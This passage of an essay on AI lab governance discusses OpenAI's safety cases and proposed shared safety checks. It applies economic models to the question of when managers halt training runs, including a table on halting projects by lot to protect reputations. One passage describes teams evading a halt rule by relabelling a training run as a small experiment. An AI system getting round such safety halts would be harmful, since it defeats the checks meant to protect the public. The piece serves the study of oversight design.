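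OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. By November OpenAI said it had introduced them, and that its new requirements were slowing the release of models. It is still unknown whether safety cases stop the runs that should be stopped.

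The greatest weakness is that the team that wants to continue plays a large part in making the safety case. That puts it in the position of the manager who provides just enough evidence to prevent a stop. The guidelines require records that nobody can alter, and let auditors and the board's committee check the case. These measures make results harder to hide. But in Orlov and colleagues' model, the manager can't hide results and the board still gains nothing, because the manager chooses what to measure. A safety case therefore needs some tests that the team did not choose.

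One part of the guidelines does require the company to begin pausing all affected training if someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw.

OpenAI has since proposed that all developers show their safeguards are adequate before their models exceed agreed capability limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would be how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify the limits or what would count as passing. Adner and Levinthal would want both settled first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That body could settle these details, although companies that set their own pass mark have an interest in making it easy to meet.

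Strict conditions conflict with the value of keeping an option open. In the earlier example, a team whose first test failed could ask for 10 to test a different use of its work. The request was worth 8 to the firm if the team's estimate was accurate and −4 if it was too optimistic. A board that can't tell which estimates are accurate should approve all such requests if more than a third of the estimates are accurate, and otherwise refuse them all. If every extension also causes an expected harm of 2 to people outside the firm, more than half of the estimates need to be accurate. Boards of AI firms should therefore be stricter about extensions than the boards of most other companies.

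Guo's moving deadline is a possible compromise. The deadline is extended for results the board can see for itself, but not for new proposals. For an AI model, such a result might be passing an outside evaluator's test.

### Halts that reveal less

Managers in Kanodia and colleagues' model persist because switching projects reveals that they recognized the right one late. A firm could make stopping less revealing by also halting some projects for reasons unrelated to their managers.

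In the original example, 10 of 100 able managers and 30 of 100 others had the wrong project, and only about 54% of them switched.

Suppose a rule first halts 20% of all projects, chosen by lot for inspection. That halts 20 able managers and 20 others. Among the remaining 160 managers, 8 able ones and 24 others have the wrong project. Suppose these 32 all stop too, and observers can't tell them from the managers halted by lot. Of the 72 halted managers, 28 are able, so their reputation is 28/72, or 0.39, instead of 0.25. Those who continue still have a reputation of 0.56. Stopping now costs a manager about 17.4 in future wages instead of 31.25, so a manager who gains 28 by stopping will always stop.

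| Share of projects halted by lot | Reputation after a halt | Wage lost by stopping | Sound projects halted, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 31.3 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.28 | 27.9 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.39 | 17.4 | 32 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 10.4 | 80 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 6.8 | 144 |

For these managers, halting 3% of projects would be just enough, so a 20% rule is far more than the firm needs. Without a rule, about 19 managers persist with the wrong project at a loss of 28 each, or about 520 in total. The 20% rule is worth having only if each needless halt costs less than about 16. Under the 3% rule, a needless halt could cost more than 100 and the rule would still be worth having.

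The gain disappears if the halts are related to ability. Suppose the rule halts 10% of able managers' projects and 30% of other managers' projects, which set off more alarms. A halted manager then has a reputation of 0.27, one who continues has 0.62, and a manager loses 35 by stopping, more than with no rule. Safety alarms are supposed to respond to trouble, so the halts that OpenAI's monitors trigger probably do little to protect the reputation of managers who stop. A firm that wanted this protection would have to add random inspections.

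The rule also fails if managers bear only a small part of the loss. An employee who receives a tenth of the gain from stopping gets 2.8, but would still lose almost 7 in wages even if managers halted nine projects in ten.

People may also find ways around a rule. Halac and Kremer cite a newspaper report on Chinese banks that evaded limits on rolling over loans. The banks had informal lenders give borrowers short-term credit to repay their loans, then issued new loans two or three weeks later. An AI team facing a halt might relabel a training run as a small experiment.

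Halting projects at random to protect reputations is so far only a theoretical idea. Making halts routine might have some of the same effect without needless halts. Zvi reports that Altman described the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the normal course of business. If a firm regularly holds models back, people can infer less about a model's builders from each decision to do so.

### Secrecy and public accountability

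Automatic halts protect managers only while observers don't know which halts were automatic. A halted project that soon restarts unchanged was probably sound, so the firm would also have to avoid disclosing what changed during the halt. But the public needs to know why an AI firm halted to judge whether it halts when it should. OpenAI's guidelines require it to publish its findings after investigating a serious incident, and to tell affected third parties as soon as possible.

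When other people may be in danger, openness should take priority over secrecy because they need the information to protect themselves. The benefit of secrecy depends on an untested model and may be small for employees who bear little of the loss. Secrecy is easier to defend when a project is wasting only the firm's money.

A firm may be able to keep some of the protection after a safety incident. The public needs to know what the model did, which safeguard failed and what the company changed. It has less need to know which team leader asked for the halt, or whether that leader noticed the problem late. The board can know all of this, but a manager who hopes for promotion within the firm will then still worry about the board's opinion. And at a company with only one or two large training runs, everyone in the industry may already know who was in charge.
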